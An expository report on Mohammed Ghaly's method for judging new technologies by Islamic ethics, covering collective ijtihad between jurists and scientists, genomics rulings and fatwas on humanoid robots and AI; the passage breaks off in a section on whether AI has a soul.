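# Mohammed Ghaly's method for the Islamic ethical evaluation of new technologies, and its application to AI

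## What is Ghaly's method, and what gap is it meant to fill?

Mohammed Ghaly, professor of Islam and biomedical ethics at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, studies how Muslims should judge new technologies. He began with medicine and genetics and later extended this work to artificial intelligence. Gulf governments are investing in AI and have written principles and strategies for it. They often say that local values matter, but by Ghaly's account they have drawn almost nothing from Islamic ethics.

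Ghaly reviewed three of these documents in 2023. Smart Dubai, the emirate's digital office, issued AI ethics principles in 2019 under four headings: ethics, security, humanity and inclusiveness. It addressed them to the AI community worldwide, hoping for policies everyone could agree on, and Islamic values play hardly any part in them. Qatar's national AI strategy, from the same year, has six pillars, the last of which is ethics and public policy. The strategy calls for a framework that fits both the local context and international norms, but gives no real details of one. It mentions Islamic philosophy in passing, as having helped the shift from sense-based to intellectual perception. In August 2022 the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority promised to respect cultural values alongside global standards. Almost the only concrete sign of this is a privacy note that counts tribal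 origin and religious belief as sensitive data.

AI had meanwhile entered religious life directly. In 2019, Dubai's government launched Virtual Ifta, an automated service for answering religious questions, starting with about two hundred on ritual prayer. In an April 2023 talk, *Islamic Ethical Discourse on AI*, Ghaly named the replacement of religious officials by AI as one of three challenges for Muslims. He also pointed to the international search for "transcultural" AI principles, which Gulf drafters try to balance against their region's religion and culture, and to how AI can make people reconsider their whole worldview when they only wanted a ruling on one product.

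Ghaly studied at Al-Azhar in Cairo, the best-known seat of Sunni learning, and then at Leiden in the Netherlands, where he earned his doctorate and taught until 2013. He heads the Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics (CILE) at Hamad Bin Khalifa University, where he also leads a project to build IslamGPT, an AI tool for Arabic sources. He is the founding editor of the *Journal of Islamic Ethics* and chaired the first World Congress of Bioethics held in the Arab world.

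Ghaly has two replies to a Gulf official who might object that a code for engineers everywhere should stick to principles anyone can accept, and that nobody needs scripture to want fair and explainable software. He argues that religious views of AI matter to the people who live by them, and that an international debate with almost only secular participants is not diverse. He does not want Muslims to withdraw into a debate of their own. In WISH's *Genomics in the Gulf Region and Islamic Ethics*, a 2016 report for a Qatari health foundation, he and his colleagues wrote that Islamic bioethics should learn from discussions outside the tradition. In 2025 he and five co-authors published *Religion Welcome Here*, an article on a "pluriversal" approach to religion in global bioethics, meaning one with room for several worldviews side by side. This is a good argument for including religious people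 in the discussion, but it does not show that they would reach different conclusions from anyone else, which depends on how they reason.

### The basic terms

Sharia is the religious and moral order that Muslims believe God has revealed. Fiqh, or Islamic jurisprudence, is the human work of deriving practical rulings from the sources of sharia. The main sources are the Quran and the Sunna, which is the example of the Prophet Muhammad. Jurists can get fiqh wrong, and they have disagreed about much of it for over a thousand years. When a question is unsettled, a qualified scholar reasons independently from the sources, a practice called ijtihad. A fatwa is a religious opinion that a qualified scholar, called a mufti, gives in answer to someone's question. Unlike a court judgment, it is not binding.

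The Quran does not mention genome sequencing or neural networks, so scholars assessing them rely mostly on ijtihad (independent reasoning). In Hamad Bin Khalifa University's *Between Principle and Practice*, Ghaly described the Quran and Sunna as "an overall moral reference" for modern bioethical questions. Reaching a position on any one issue also requires a "complex and multi-layered process" of examination.

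A ruling puts an act in one of five classes: obligatory, recommended, permissible, reprehensible or forbidden. Muslims should avoid reprehensible acts, but God does not strictly prohibit them. This scale allows finer judgments than a yes or no. In *Islamic Ethics and Incidental Findings*, Ghaly (2024) uses it to judge whether patients should be told about genetic test results that fall outside the question the doctor was asking. In the chapter *Ethical Judgment of What (Not) to Be Disclosed*, he uses the American College of Medical Genetics' list of findings as his example of what it is recommended to disclose, and argues for this from Islamic teaching on seeking and providing medical care. His example of a reprehensible disclosure is genetic ancestry, which concerns a person's distant lineage. A finding can move from one class to another as the science improves.

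Much of this sorting consists of weighing benefit against harm. In *Muslim Jurists’ Contribution to Islamic Bioethics*, an essay for the University of Notre Dame's Contending Modernities, Ghaly likened the practice to the risk-benefit assessment of mainstream bioethics and counted it among the tools that jurists use most on medical technology. Jurists may not use it to get round a clear prohibition, as AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Yaqeen Institute, an American Muslim research organisation. They also cite a traditional maxim that puts preventing harm ahead of securing benefit. Taken literally, the maxim would rule out nearly every technology, since nearly all carry some risk. In practice, then, the judgement depends heavily on how large and how likely the harm is, which are partly questions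 for specialists.

### The method, step by step

Ghaly uses his method more than he describes it, so this report reconstructs the five steps below from his writings. He comes closest to stating them when he criticises fatwas that treated humanoid robots as idols. He says their main fault is that the muftis paid too little attention to context, both to historical change and to how robots work.

Ghaly's method starts with the facts, because a jurist needs a correct perception of a case (*tasawwur sahih*) before ruling on it. With modern technology, jurists can seldom get this alone. In his Contending Modernities essay, Ghaly notes that today's jurists train only in Arabic and the religious disciplines, so they depend on scientists to explain the biology, an arrangement known as collective ijtihad. He gave Hamad Bin Khalifa University the example of marriage between cousins. Many religious scholars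 saw such marriages as generally permissible because no scriptural text prohibits them, but geneticists and doctors warned of inherited disease in the children, especially where other risk factors are present. The marriages remained permissible, but many Muslim countries then introduced genetic testing before marriage, and religious scholars encouraged couples to take the test.

Next, Ghaly wants the scholar to survey the full range of earlier scholars' opinions, including minority ones. A mufti who reports only the majority view leaves the questioner thinking that Muslim scholars have always agreed, which they rarely have. But a wide survey also makes it easier to choose the most convenient opinion, which jurists have long warned against, and a modern scholar who likes a technology will often find some medieval authority to permit it. Ghaly does not accept a dissenting view just because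 it exists. On the value of work, for instance, he reports the dissenters at length and then sides with the majority.

The underlying reason (*illa*) for a ruling can decide between competing opinions. In the textbook case, most jurists take intoxication to be the reason for the ban on wine, so the ban covers other intoxicating drinks but not grape juice. If the reason no longer applies, the ruling may no longer apply either. Ghaly's history of printing illustrates how far opinion can move when circumstances change. When the printing press reached the Muslim world, various religious scholars issued fatwas against using it for the Quran or for religious books in general. Once the technology had proved its worth and people had dealt with the ethical worries, scholars accepted it and eventually called it a blessed practice.

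This is probably the most powerful step and also the easiest to dispute. The texts do not always give the reason for a prohibition, so jurists have to infer it and may disagree. If a ruling rests on two reasons, the disappearance of one does not settle whether the ruling still applies. Someone also has to decide whether a reason has disappeared, which is a judgment about society as much as about texts.

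A jurist who reasons by analogy must also choose the right precedent, because a new thing usually resembles several old ones and the ruling depends on the choice. For humanoid robots, Ghaly rejects idols as the precedent and chooses automata, the self-moving mechanical figures that Muslim engineers built in the Middle Ages. He gives much more weight to a thing's purpose and role in society than to its appearance.

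Ghaly then gives a verdict, which is often permission with conditions. On AI in the workplace, he finds no insurmountable barrier in the Islamic tradition, provided that people do not adopt it at the expense of the moral values that belong to work. The genetic ancestry example, in which he opposes disclosure, suggests that the method does not always lead to conditional permission.

### Why fiqh is not enough

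These steps come mostly from jurisprudence, and Ghaly reports with some sympathy the complaint that jurisprudence is too narrow. In the Contending Modernities essay, he explains that the jurists who write on bioethics are generalists who apply the same training to finance, politics and medicine. They are usually confident that techniques that worked for banking will also work for biotechnology. Critics regret that theologians, philosophers and Sufis (Islamic mystics) have contributed almost nothing of substance.

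Ghaly (2013), in *Islamic Bioethics in the Twenty-first Century*, had already largely agreed with criticisms made by two colleagues. The bioethicist Henk ten Have had argued that a field focused on reproductive medicine, genetics and organ donation was poorly equipped to address poverty, inequality, pandemics and environmental damage. Willem Drees, who specialises in religion and science, had observed that Islamic bioethics contained little independent philosophy and little explicit thought about how to interpret scripture. Ghaly agreed that the field should bring in specialists in theology and the philosophy of religion alongside the experts in Islamic law.

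Ghaly's work on AI and labour illustrates what the other disciplines can add. Jurists treat work largely as a way for people to support themselves and their dependants. Those who are able to earn must provide this support, and earning more is commendable because it raises their standard of living and leaves something for those in need. These reasons for working all depend on the need for income, so they would lose much of their force if machines provided it.

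The philosophers al-Tawhidi and Miskawayh, who corresponded on the subject around the year 1000, gave a different kind of reason. They held that the human psyche is never idle while awake, so a person without purposeful work will turn to something useless. Theologians started from God's guarantee to provide for every creature. They observed that provision does not normally arrive by itself and concluded that people must seek it, as birds and ants do.

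Some Sufis thought that working for a living shows a lack of trust in God. Al-Muhasibi, a ninth-century Sufi master, answered that trust is in the heart, where physical labour does not disturb it, and that trust involving both heart and body is the higher kind. This debate bears on whether a comfortable life without work would be a good one, a question the rules on maintenance hardly address, though it does not amount to a ruling on AI.

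### How much work do the higher objectives do?

Many Muslim writers on ethics start from the maqasid, the higher objectives of sharia, traditionally the protection of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. They ask which of these goods a technology serves and which it threatens. Judging by his own texts, Ghaly relies rather little on this list, even though it is easy to apply to new subjects.

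Ghaly edited *Islamic Perspectives on the Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (2016), which came out of a seminar of religious scholars, biomedical scientists and Western bioethicists. Jasser Auda, Ahmed Raissouni and Ali al-Qaradaghi wrote its chapters on the maqasid. Ghaly's own chapter reviews earlier attempts to find Islamic principles for medicine and divides them into two approaches. Writers in the "instrumentalist" group start with Western principles, usually the four that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed (autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice), and then look for support in the Quran and Sunna. Ghaly writes that the Islamic tradition serves them "as a possible justifier for already existing assumptions". Writers in the "indigenous" group try to derive principles from scripture, Islamic law and its maxims.

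The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. Gamal Serour, an Egyptian gynaecologist whom Ghaly places among the instrumentalists, accepted the four principles but wanted to add a fifth, against the commercial exploitation of the human person. Still, the distinction helps explain Ghaly's dissatisfaction with the Gulf documents, whose drafters hardly looked for Islamic support, let alone Islamic principles.

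Ghaly seems to use the maqasid more to widen the agenda than to reach verdicts. He endorsed them most clearly in 2013, when he wrote that the "narrow" approach, which looks for detailed rulings on whether a practice is permissible, could become a "wide" one if bioethicists brought in these higher objectives. He offered this as a programme for the field, with ten Have's large subjects in mind. When he evaluates particular technologies, he mostly argues on other grounds. The book on incidental findings uses the five classes of acts. His case on AI and work relies on religious accountability, the soul, moral excellence (*ihsan*) and the underlying reasons of older rulings. Intellect is one of the five objectives, but in a September 2024 lecture he discussed it as the human attribute on which accountability to God depends, as CILE (2024) reported.

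Other writers on AI take a top-down approach. Elmahjub (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics*, relies on *maslaha*, the good, defined as an ethical state of affairs in harmony with divine will. Islamic jurisprudence allows a welfare-based reading of *maslaha*, which supports building the technical infrastructure to get the most benefit from AI. It also allows a duty-based reading, which lets a Muslim refuse to treat the sum of benefits as the only measure of what is right. Elmahjub keeps both, which fits the paper's argument for pluralism in AI ethics, but an appeal to *maslaha* does not decide between them when they disagree about a particular system.

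AbuTaleb and colleagues get closer to engineering. They concede that the general objectives are too broad to regulate algorithms directly, so they add intermediate stages. From the protection of intellect they derive an aim for generative AI, which is that it should transparently support human moral reasoning, not deceptively replace it. From that aim they derive design rules, such as requiring a system to disclose its limitations or refer personal religious questions to a qualified human scholar. They also add five conditions for weighing benefits and harms. Two of these, verifying that a new case really falls under the old legal category and understanding the actual circumstances, would fit well in Ghaly's method. They do not try to settle every case. On facial recognition, which can help find missing children and has also helped the Chinese authorities persecute Uyghurs, they set out the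 considerations and leave the choice to scholars.

The difference between the two routes matters most where a technology has no good precedent. Ghaly needs an older ruling or concept to start from, and the fatwas he examines answer questions about things that people are already making. AbuTaleb and colleagues think Muslims went wrong with social media because religious guidance came only after habits had formed. Ghaly sees part of this problem, at least in medicine, where he told Hamad Bin Khalifa University that scholars must move on from "just issuing fatwas" to a full bioethical discourse. Starting from the objectives lets a scholar talk to engineers before a product exists. But two scholars could derive quite different aims from the protection of intellect, and it would be hard to show that either was mistaken. An argument from precedent is easier to check, because readers can find out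 whether earlier jurists really ruled as the mufti claims and whether their reason still applies.

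## Why should religious scholars and scientists deliberate together?

Whether the reason behind an old ruling still applies is often a scientific question, and jurists have long consulted outsiders on such questions. Premodern muftis, for example, turned to doctors, veterinarians and architects. Ghaly (2015), in *Biomedical Scientists as Co-Muftis*, divides the work on a new question into two elements. The informative element is getting the facts right, which is the correct perception that his method starts from. The normative element is applying scripture and the jurists' methods of interpretation to those facts, usually to reach a ruling. Muslim scholars past and present agree almost unanimously that outside experts may help with the facts, but they have kept the ruling for themselves.

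By the late twentieth century, occasional consultation no longer seemed enough. The Syrian jurist Mustafa al-Zarqa argued that ijtihad by individuals had once been necessary but could now cause harm. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, an Egyptian-born scholar based in Qatar, pointed out that Averroes had mastered both medicine and law, which hardly anyone could still do. Doctors wanted help too, and a South African association of Muslim doctors and a university department in Jeddah sent al-Qaradawi questions on about seventeen bioethical issues.

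Three institutions made collective ijtihad a regular practice in the 1980s. The Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences (IOMS) in Kuwait has been the most active, and its seminars deal only with bioethics. It coordinates with the International Islamic Fiqh Academy (IIFA) in Jeddah, founded in 1981, and the Islamic Fiqh Academy in Mecca, founded in 1977, which both take up medicine only occasionally. Collective ijtihad has not replaced individual ijtihad, since scholars who attend these meetings still publish their own opinions.

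The scientists largely set the agenda, sometimes against the jurists' wishes. Many jurists disapprove of ruling on hypothetical cases, so after scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, the Egyptian gynaecologist Hassan Hathut wrote a paper to persuade the jurists that human cloning was worth discussing before anyone could do it. AbuTaleb and colleagues' complaint that religious guidance arrives after a technology has taken hold applies less here. However, none of the three institutions clearly states how it picks its scientists. Ghaly found that the regular participants are committed Muslims who take part unpaid, and that nearly all have postgraduate degrees from Europe or America. Jurists trust them, but they are a small group.

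### Two cases in which the facts changed the ruling

In October 1989 the Jordanian scholar Muhammad al-Ashqar gave the IOMS a paper defending testicle transplants. The usual objection was that the recipient's wife would conceive with the donor's sperm, which would mix lineages, and Islam forbids that. Al-Ashqar answered that a transplanted organ belongs entirely to the recipient, because his brain controls it and he feels the pain if something goes wrong with it. He added that the donor might be dead, and asked how a dead man could make a woman pregnant.

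About ten scientists explained the biology to al-Ashqar. The cells that produce sperm form in the fourth to sixth week of the donor's own development as a foetus, and they keep producing the donor's sperm after the organ is transplanted. When al-Ashqar asked whether a surgeon could empty the testicles first, the scientists told him it would make no difference, since the same cells would produce the new sperm. They repeated each point in different words until he said he had understood. He withdrew his opinion in a postscript to his paper, and the IOMS and later the IIFA adopted the conclusion that such transplants are impermissible.

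This is one of the clearest successes of the division of labour, although a former mufti of Tunisia had put some pressure on al-Ashqar by proposing that he either change his opinion or have his paper left out of the proceedings. The ruling drew on both biology, which showed whose sperm it was, and Islamic law, which supplied the premise that a couple may not conceive with a third person's sperm.

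The maximum length of pregnancy is a similar case. In Islamic law, it determines whether a child born after a divorce or a husband's death can be the husband's. The Hanafi school set the limit at two years, and other Sunni schools allowed five or more. Jurists had medical authority for such long pregnancies. Avicenna, the eleventh-century physician, reported, on the word of someone he trusted, that a woman had given birth after four years to a child who already had teeth.

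When another Jordanian scholar, Umar al-Ashqar, reviewed these opinions for an IOMS seminar, he cited no modern medicine. Doctors there told him that a pregnancy of several years was impossible, and in his revised paper he called the old view clearly mistaken. The participants reasoned that the placenta can feed a foetus for at most forty-two weeks, added some weeks for rare cases, and recommended a maximum of 330 days. They also mentioned the one-year limit in some countries' legal codes, a more cautious figure that partly accommodated the jurists' position.

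However, the thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarafi, whom Ghaly discusses in his 2024 book for a different purpose, knew that very long pregnancies were much less likely than adultery. He accepted them anyway, because he believed that God is kind to his servants and wants their faults concealed, and that the law should make adultery hard to prove. If other jurists thought as he did, the long limit was partly a way of protecting women and children, and correcting the medicine removed some of that protection. Ghaly does not draw this conclusion about the 330 days, but al-Qarafi's reasoning suggests that even here the facts and the values were harder to separate than the official division of labour implied.

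### The 1985 seminar on the beginning of life

The division had already broken down in January 1985, when about eighty scholars and scientists met in Kuwait to discuss when human life begins. The answer affects abortion, embryo research and contraceptive devices that stop a fertilised egg from implanting. *The Beginning Of Human Life* (Ghaly, 2012) reconstructs the debate from the published proceedings. One camp held that human life begins at conception, and the other that it begins at ensoulment, when God breathes the soul into the foetus. Both camps included jurists and doctors.

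The main text for ensoulment is a Prophetic tradition that goes back to Ibn Masud, a companion of the Prophet. It describes three stages in the womb: a drop for forty days, then a clot and a lump of flesh for "a similar period" each. After that, an angel comes and the soul enters. Most of those who favoured ensoulment added the three periods to get 120 days.

Mukhtar al-Mahdi, an Egyptian neurologist, arrived at 84 days. He listed five developments in the twelfth week of pregnancy that he thought showed the brain had begun to work, including more coordinated movement, breathing-like motions and measurable electrical signals. He argued that if human life ends when the brain dies, it should begin when the brain first functions. He also cited the version of the tradition in Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj's collection, which has two extra words, so that the embryo becomes a clot "in this" for a similar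 period. Al-Mahdi took this to mean that each stage starts during the one before, so the three periods overlap and total less than 120 days.

But overlap alone is compatible with many totals besides 84, and al-Mahdi chose the one that matched his embryology. None of the religious scholars could recall a jurist who had read the tradition this way, and nobody adopted his view. Hathut, who believed that life begins at conception, rejected the whole attempt to tie ensoulment to the nervous system. He said that the soul belongs to the unseen world and that science cannot examine it.

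The deliberations were an exchange between jurists and scientists, rather than doctors forcing science on reluctant jurists. Abd al-Qadir al-Ammari, a Yemeni religious scholar in the conception camp, also wanted the stages to overlap. He argued that the word "then" in the tradition could simply mean "and". A physician, Isam al-Shirbini, corrected him by citing a Quranic passage on creation in which "then" follows the verb "began" and must indicate sequence. Jurists also influenced scientists. Ahmad al-Qadi, a physician, and Abd al-Hafiz Hilmi, a zoologist, first placed the start of human life at conception, but moved it to implantation after the argument over contraceptive devices.

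According to the final text, life begins when sperm and egg unite, the embryo deserves respect once it settles in the womb, and it gains greater sanctity at ensoulment. The text left open whether ensoulment comes at 40 or 120 days. It also avoided specifying whether "life" meant human life, the question that had divided the two camps.

### Scientists as "co-muftis"

Ghaly uses the term "co-muftis" for scientists who began as informants to the jurists and ended up interpreting scripture and helping to write the rulings. He thinks this systematic involvement may be unprecedented in the history of Islamic legal thought.

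Some religious scholars objected from the start. At the 1985 seminar, al-Ammari asked the doctors to keep to biomedical information and leave the Quran and the Prophetic traditions to specialists. In 2010 Ahmad al-Duwayhi, a Saudi professor of legal theory, made the same case at greater length. He argued that experts may establish the facts but are not qualified to issue fatwas, which only competent and devout religious scholars may do. He was especially troubled that many lay Muslims had come to prefer asking a doctor what Islam teaches about organ transplants.

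Al-Shirbini had immediately answered al-Ammari that neither group could examine the question fully without the other. He added that the doctors in the room were "not only physicians but also Muslim physicians", entitled to scrutinise rulings and to understand the scriptural evidence as far as they could.

Al-Duwayhi is right that interpreting a tradition takes training. Al-Mahdi's argument depended on variant wordings and Arabic grammar, on which a neurologist has no special authority. But al-Shirbini claimed only a right to scrutinise rulings, which is weaker than a right to issue them. The al-Mahdi episode suggests that open discussion does little harm when the jurists present can judge an amateur reading. The danger is greater at the drafting stage, where participants have to agree on one text.

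Muhammad Naim Yasin, another Jordanian jurist, saw this and proposed a compromise. Everyone could speak on everything during the discussion, but each group would keep to its own specialism when drafting the conclusions. The compromise failed. The drafting committee had five religious scholars and five scientists, and the argument continued into the closing session. Al-Qaradawi, who was chairing, complained that Hathut and al-Qadi had spent three days trying to force their opinion on the jurists. He said the jurists had made concessions and now the doctors should make some. It is not obvious why a religious ruling negotiated in this way should have more authority than a single careful scholar's.

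The later history of surplus embryos from fertility treatment raises the same doubt. In October 1989, an IOMS seminar reported a majority view that allowed research on them. Five months later, the IIFA concluded that doctors must let them die naturally. Ghaly cites an earlier explanation that influential opponents of the research attended the second meeting while important defenders were absent. He adds that the IIFA participants relied heavily on the principle of blocking the means to evil, which is close to a slippery-slope argument. Opinion shifted again once stem cell research promised treatments, and by 2007 the IOMS thought it better to use the embryos than to waste them. Ghaly takes this as proof that collective ijtihad leaves room for diversity, but it also means that the outcome can depend on who was invited.

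### Ghaly's diagnosis, and whether he has a remedy

In his later Contending Modernities essay, Ghaly attributes the breakdown partly to some scientists' eagerness to pass judgement, but more to the nature of the biomedical sciences. Jurists, and some scientists, treat biomedical information as neutral, when it often implies a position on values. The disciplines also have their own terms, biases, and ways of establishing facts and reasoning from them. For example, a jurist can date the start of life by ensoulment because a Prophetic tradition gives the number of days, while a physician needs something measurable.

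One of Ghaly's examples from 2015 supports joint deliberation better than he seems to notice. The Saudi jurist Bakr Abu Zayd had argued that brain death cannot be real death, since doctors speak of living newborns "without a brain". Ghaly treats this as a factual mistake, which doctors corrected by explaining that these infants lack the cerebral hemispheres but have a working brain stem. The anatomy is a matter of fact, but classifying someone with a working brain stem as alive and someone without one as dead is partly a decision about what to count as death. One of the doctors present acknowledged this when he asked the meeting to decide which condition it would recognise as real death.

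Ghaly describes the scientists' role more than he proposes solutions to the problems it raises. He presents "co-mufti" as the best label for what scientists now do, but doesn't say whether they should do it or how far their authority extends. He thinks anthropologists and philosophers of medicine should join the discussions, but warns that adding disciplines may bring new difficulties, since adding one has already caused trouble. He doesn't propose a rule for who prevails when religious scholars and scientists cannot agree on a text.

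Ghaly's own practice suggests a partial answer. *Islamic Ethics and the Genome Question* (2019), which he edited, grew out of a 2017 seminar in Qatar with contributors from several disciplines. For his book on incidental findings, geneticists in the Gulf brought him their questions and explained the science, and he worked out the ethical argument himself. He also drafted a national policy on genomics for Qatar's health ministry. A single author can keep an argument consistent in a way a committee of ten cannot, but readers then depend on that author having understood the geneticists.

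### What genomics added

From 1993 to 2013, the main question in Islamic discussions of genomics was whether Muslims should take part. The answer was overwhelmingly yes, and some called taking part a collective duty. After Qatar and Saudi Arabia launched national genome projects in December 2013, the questions became more practical.

In *Islamic Ethical Perspectives on Human Genome Editing*, Ghaly (2019) describes a dispute that genetics cannot settle. Some religious scholars see no harm in editing genes to make people taller or more intelligent, because they think human nature can improve. The IOMS and both fiqh academies hold that God created humans in the best form, and that medicine is therefore limited to restoring health. Ghaly also criticises the scholars for giving too little thought to future generations. They seem to assume that parents can consent to germline changes, which descendants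 inherit, as guardians consent for a child. He accepts that parents may decide specific matters for their own children, but doubts that this authority extends to a long line of descendants.

Ghaly took up incidental findings, which the collective meetings had hardly discussed. Some cases are fairly easy, and he holds that a doctor must disclose a finding that could save the patient's life, such as a predisposition to malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to certain anaesthetics. Misattributed paternity is the hard case. A child with a recessive disorder has normally inherited a faulty gene from each parent. If tests show that the mother carries the gene but her husband does not, he is probably not the biological father, and the doctor or researcher must decide whether to tell him.

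Ghaly concludes that telling the husband is prohibited, and his reasoning begins with lineage. A Prophetic tradition assigns the child to the marriage, and most jurists conclude that the husband is the father in religious law even if his wife committed adultery. Early jurists knew that a man and a woman both contribute physically to a child, but they still gave priority to marriage. A husband who wants to deny paternity must go before a judge and exchange solemn oaths with his wife, and most jurists do not let a DNA test replace that procedure. So disclosure would do harm without changing who the father is in religious law.

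The other half of his argument is ethical. Doctors have a duty of confidentiality, which he traces from early Muslim writings on the physician's conduct to the modern codes of the IOMS. Islam also values *satr*, the concealment of other people's sins. The test does not prove that the woman sinned, since she may have been raped. Disclosure could break up the family, stigmatise the children and endanger the woman's life. Ghaly therefore also advises laboratories to design tests narrowly to avoid such findings where possible. Yasin, whose compromise had failed in 1985, reached the same conclusion about disclosure in a 2019 article.

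Ayman Salih, a specialist in Islamic law at Qatar University, argued the opposite in a 2020 book. He held that biological descent was always the real basis of lineage, and that early jurists relied on marriage only because they lacked the conclusive test that now exists. In his view, a doctor who keeps quiet lets a wrong continue, since the husband is supporting another man's child and will leave it an inheritance. Salih also cites a case in which a wet nurse told a married couple that she had breastfed them both, which would make them milk siblings, who may not marry. The Prophet told the husband to leave his wife, although nobody had asked the nurse to speak.

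Ghaly replies that Salih reduces lineage to genes. Islamic law already recognises kinship through breastfeeding, and new techniques can give a child genetic material from more than one woman, so genetics will not always provide a simple answer. He also accuses Salih of doing "medical jurisprudence", which works out a ruling from legal sources alone and pays little attention to medical ethics. This criticism is fair on confidentiality, but Ghaly is less convincing on lineage. Milk kinship shows that some kinship does not depend on genes, but it does not show that this is true of fatherhood. The majority's continued disagreement is also not a direct enough answer to Salih's claim that marriage stood in for a missing test.

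In practice the two differ less than they seem to. Salih excuses the doctor where the law punishes disclosure, and he forbids disclosure where the woman might be killed or badly hurt with nobody to protect her. Ghaly concludes that, by Salih's own standards, the duty to disclose cannot be applied for now.

Ghaly's prohibition still doesn't settle what a doctor should tell the parents of a child with a recessive disorder, who usually want to know whether their next child will have it. If the husband is not a carrier, the risk is very low, but saying so may lead them to ask how their first child got the disorder. If the doctor avoids this by quoting the standard risk of one in four, the parents are told something false.

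## Are humanoid robots idols, and can an AI have a soul or duties?

Muslim engineers asked jurists whether Islam allows them to build robots in human form, as doctors had earlier asked about transplants and embryos. Several times between 2002 and 2013, muftis at Islamweb, a popular fatwa website, told engineers not to make robots shaped like humans or animals. Some added that the Prophet's warnings of harsh punishment for idol-makers also apply to people who build humanoid robots. The muftis said an engineer who really needed such a robot should leave off a part that no human or animal can live without, such as the head.

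Ghaly says these fatwas rest on two premises. The first is that Islam forbids statues of beings with souls, meaning humans and animals, unless a vital part is missing. The second is that a robot is like a statue. He disputes both and thinks the second is weaker.

Other muftis share Islamweb's view. Weltch, in *Is It Permissible to Produce Robots That Don’t Resemble Human Beings?*, follows a fatwa from Dar al-Mustafa, a Sufi seminary in Yemen. He counts a robot with a human shape as a forbidden three-dimensional form even if it has no human face or skin. If a Sufi seminary agrees with Islamweb, the site's strict Wahhabi reading of Islam can't fully explain its position, although Singer attributes the position to that reading in *Fatwas from Islamweb.Net on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

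### Do the reasons for banning statues still apply?

Most premodern jurists prohibited statues of humans and animals, but permitted or merely discouraged statues of things like trees and ships. They reasoned that people are more likely to worship the figure of a human or animal, and that a sculptor who makes one seems to imitate God's creation, since only God breathes a soul into a creature. According to a Prophetic tradition, on the Day of Resurrection God will challenge the makers of such statues to bring them to life. Some jurists allowed toys and teaching aids because nobody glorifies them.

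Ghaly acknowledges that the first premise therefore follows the majority view, but he objects that the muftis mentioned no other view. Some jurists of the Hanafi school considered statues of living beings only reprehensible. The tenth-century Shafi'i jurist al-Istakhri held that the ban belonged to the Prophet's lifetime, when people had only just given up idols. He pointed out that the pre-Islamic Arabs had also worshipped trees and stones, so a permanent ban would have had to cover statues of everything people admire.

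Al-Istakhri was almost alone in his time, but he has modern support. The reformist Rashid Rida (d. 1935) argued that the main purpose of the ban was to block the way to idolatry, and that it lapses where there is no such risk. Taha al-Alwani applied Rida's reasoning in a 2001 fatwa on the frieze in the United States Supreme Court's courtroom, which includes a figure of the Prophet. He even expressed gratitude to those who had put it there.

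Ghaly also faults the muftis for not asking whether the two reasons still hold. Muslim-majority countries are full of statues of national figures, and many have colleges that teach sculpture, yet there is no sign of Muslims leaving Islam to worship statues.

This argument is convincing on idolatry but less so on imitation. Al-Istakhri was right that a ban aimed only at idolatry should have covered trees and stones. But the second reason, imitation, explains why most jurists limited the ban to humans and animals, and it still applies when people no longer worship statues. Ghaly answers that modern sculptors present their work as art, without the open challenge to God's authority that he sees in pre-Islamic Mecca. That helps if the offence lies in the maker's intention, but not much if it lies in the likeness itself.

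Islamweb's muftis seem unsure how far the worry about imitation goes. In 2018 they held that AI does not challenge the belief that God alone creates beings with souls. In *Using artificial intelligence*, someone asks about neural networks that try to simulate the brain, and the mufti starts from the principle that everything is permissible unless it involves something Islam prohibits. So the muftis are much more relaxed about imitating the human brain than the human body. This is consistent if the old ban concerned only visible form, but it is hard to see why putting a head on a warehouse robot comes closer to God's creative act than building a machine that talks and reasons. Ghaly leaves open whether religious concerns will grow as robots come to resemble humans in cognition as well as appearance.

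### The automata precedent

Against the second premise, Ghaly argues that robots and statues come from different fields and serve different purposes, and that automata are the robot's closer ancestors. An automaton carries out a preset sequence of movements without someone guiding each step. Some looked and moved like people or animals and even uttered words. Al-Jazari (d. 1206), the best-known builder of automata, designed one that helped with the ritual washing before prayer.

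Ghaly's best evidence comes from al-Qarafi, the jurist who defended the very long pregnancies. Al-Qarafi accepted the majority's ban on statues of living beings. He also described a human-shaped automaton, made for the Sultan, that wished him a happy morning at the dawn prayer. Al-Qarafi built his own version, adding a second human figure, a lion and two birds, but admitted that he could not make it speak. He made another automaton, shaped like an animal, that could walk, turn and whistle.

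Ghaly infers from this that at least some early jurists did not treat automata as statues. He says he knows of no controversy about al-Qarafi's machines, inside or outside his Maliki school, but concedes that a solid conclusion would need a thorough review of the premodern legal literature. He is right to be cautious, because few jurists may have seen an automaton, and those who had might not have wanted to criticise the Sultan's. Automata also flourished while the ban on statues stood, but this is weak evidence that jurists accepted them, just as the wine common at many medieval Muslim courts is not evidence that jurists allowed it.

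Al-Qarafi's case is better evidence than silence, because he both upheld the ban and built the figures. He must have seen a difference between his figures and the banned ones, relied on an exception, or been inconsistent, but Ghaly reports no explanation from him. The modern Syrian scholar Abd al-Fattah Abu Ghudda argued that such a learned and upright jurist would never have built something categorically prohibited. This assumes that al-Qarafi acted lawfully, which is the point in dispute.

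The precedent can also be used against humanoid robots, because a figure that walks and whistles is more like a living creature than a statue is. If imitation is the problem, automata should be worse than statues. Ghaly's analogy works best for someone who already thinks that idolatry was the main concern and that a figure's usefulness weighs against that concern. On that view the analogy is good, because a robot that carries boxes has much more in common with al-Jazari's washing machine than with an idol.

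### Why Ghaly thinks AI has no soul

The line between beings with souls and everything else also determines how people should treat a robot. Muslim jurists speak of the "sanctity of the soul" (*hurmat al-ruh*), which entitles humans and animals to better treatment than objects. If a ship is in danger of sinking, for example, the crew must throw even valuable goods overboard before any animal, and animals before any human. Owners must also feed their animals, and some scholars thought that the duty of care to an animal was stronger than the duty to a slave, because a slave can complain.

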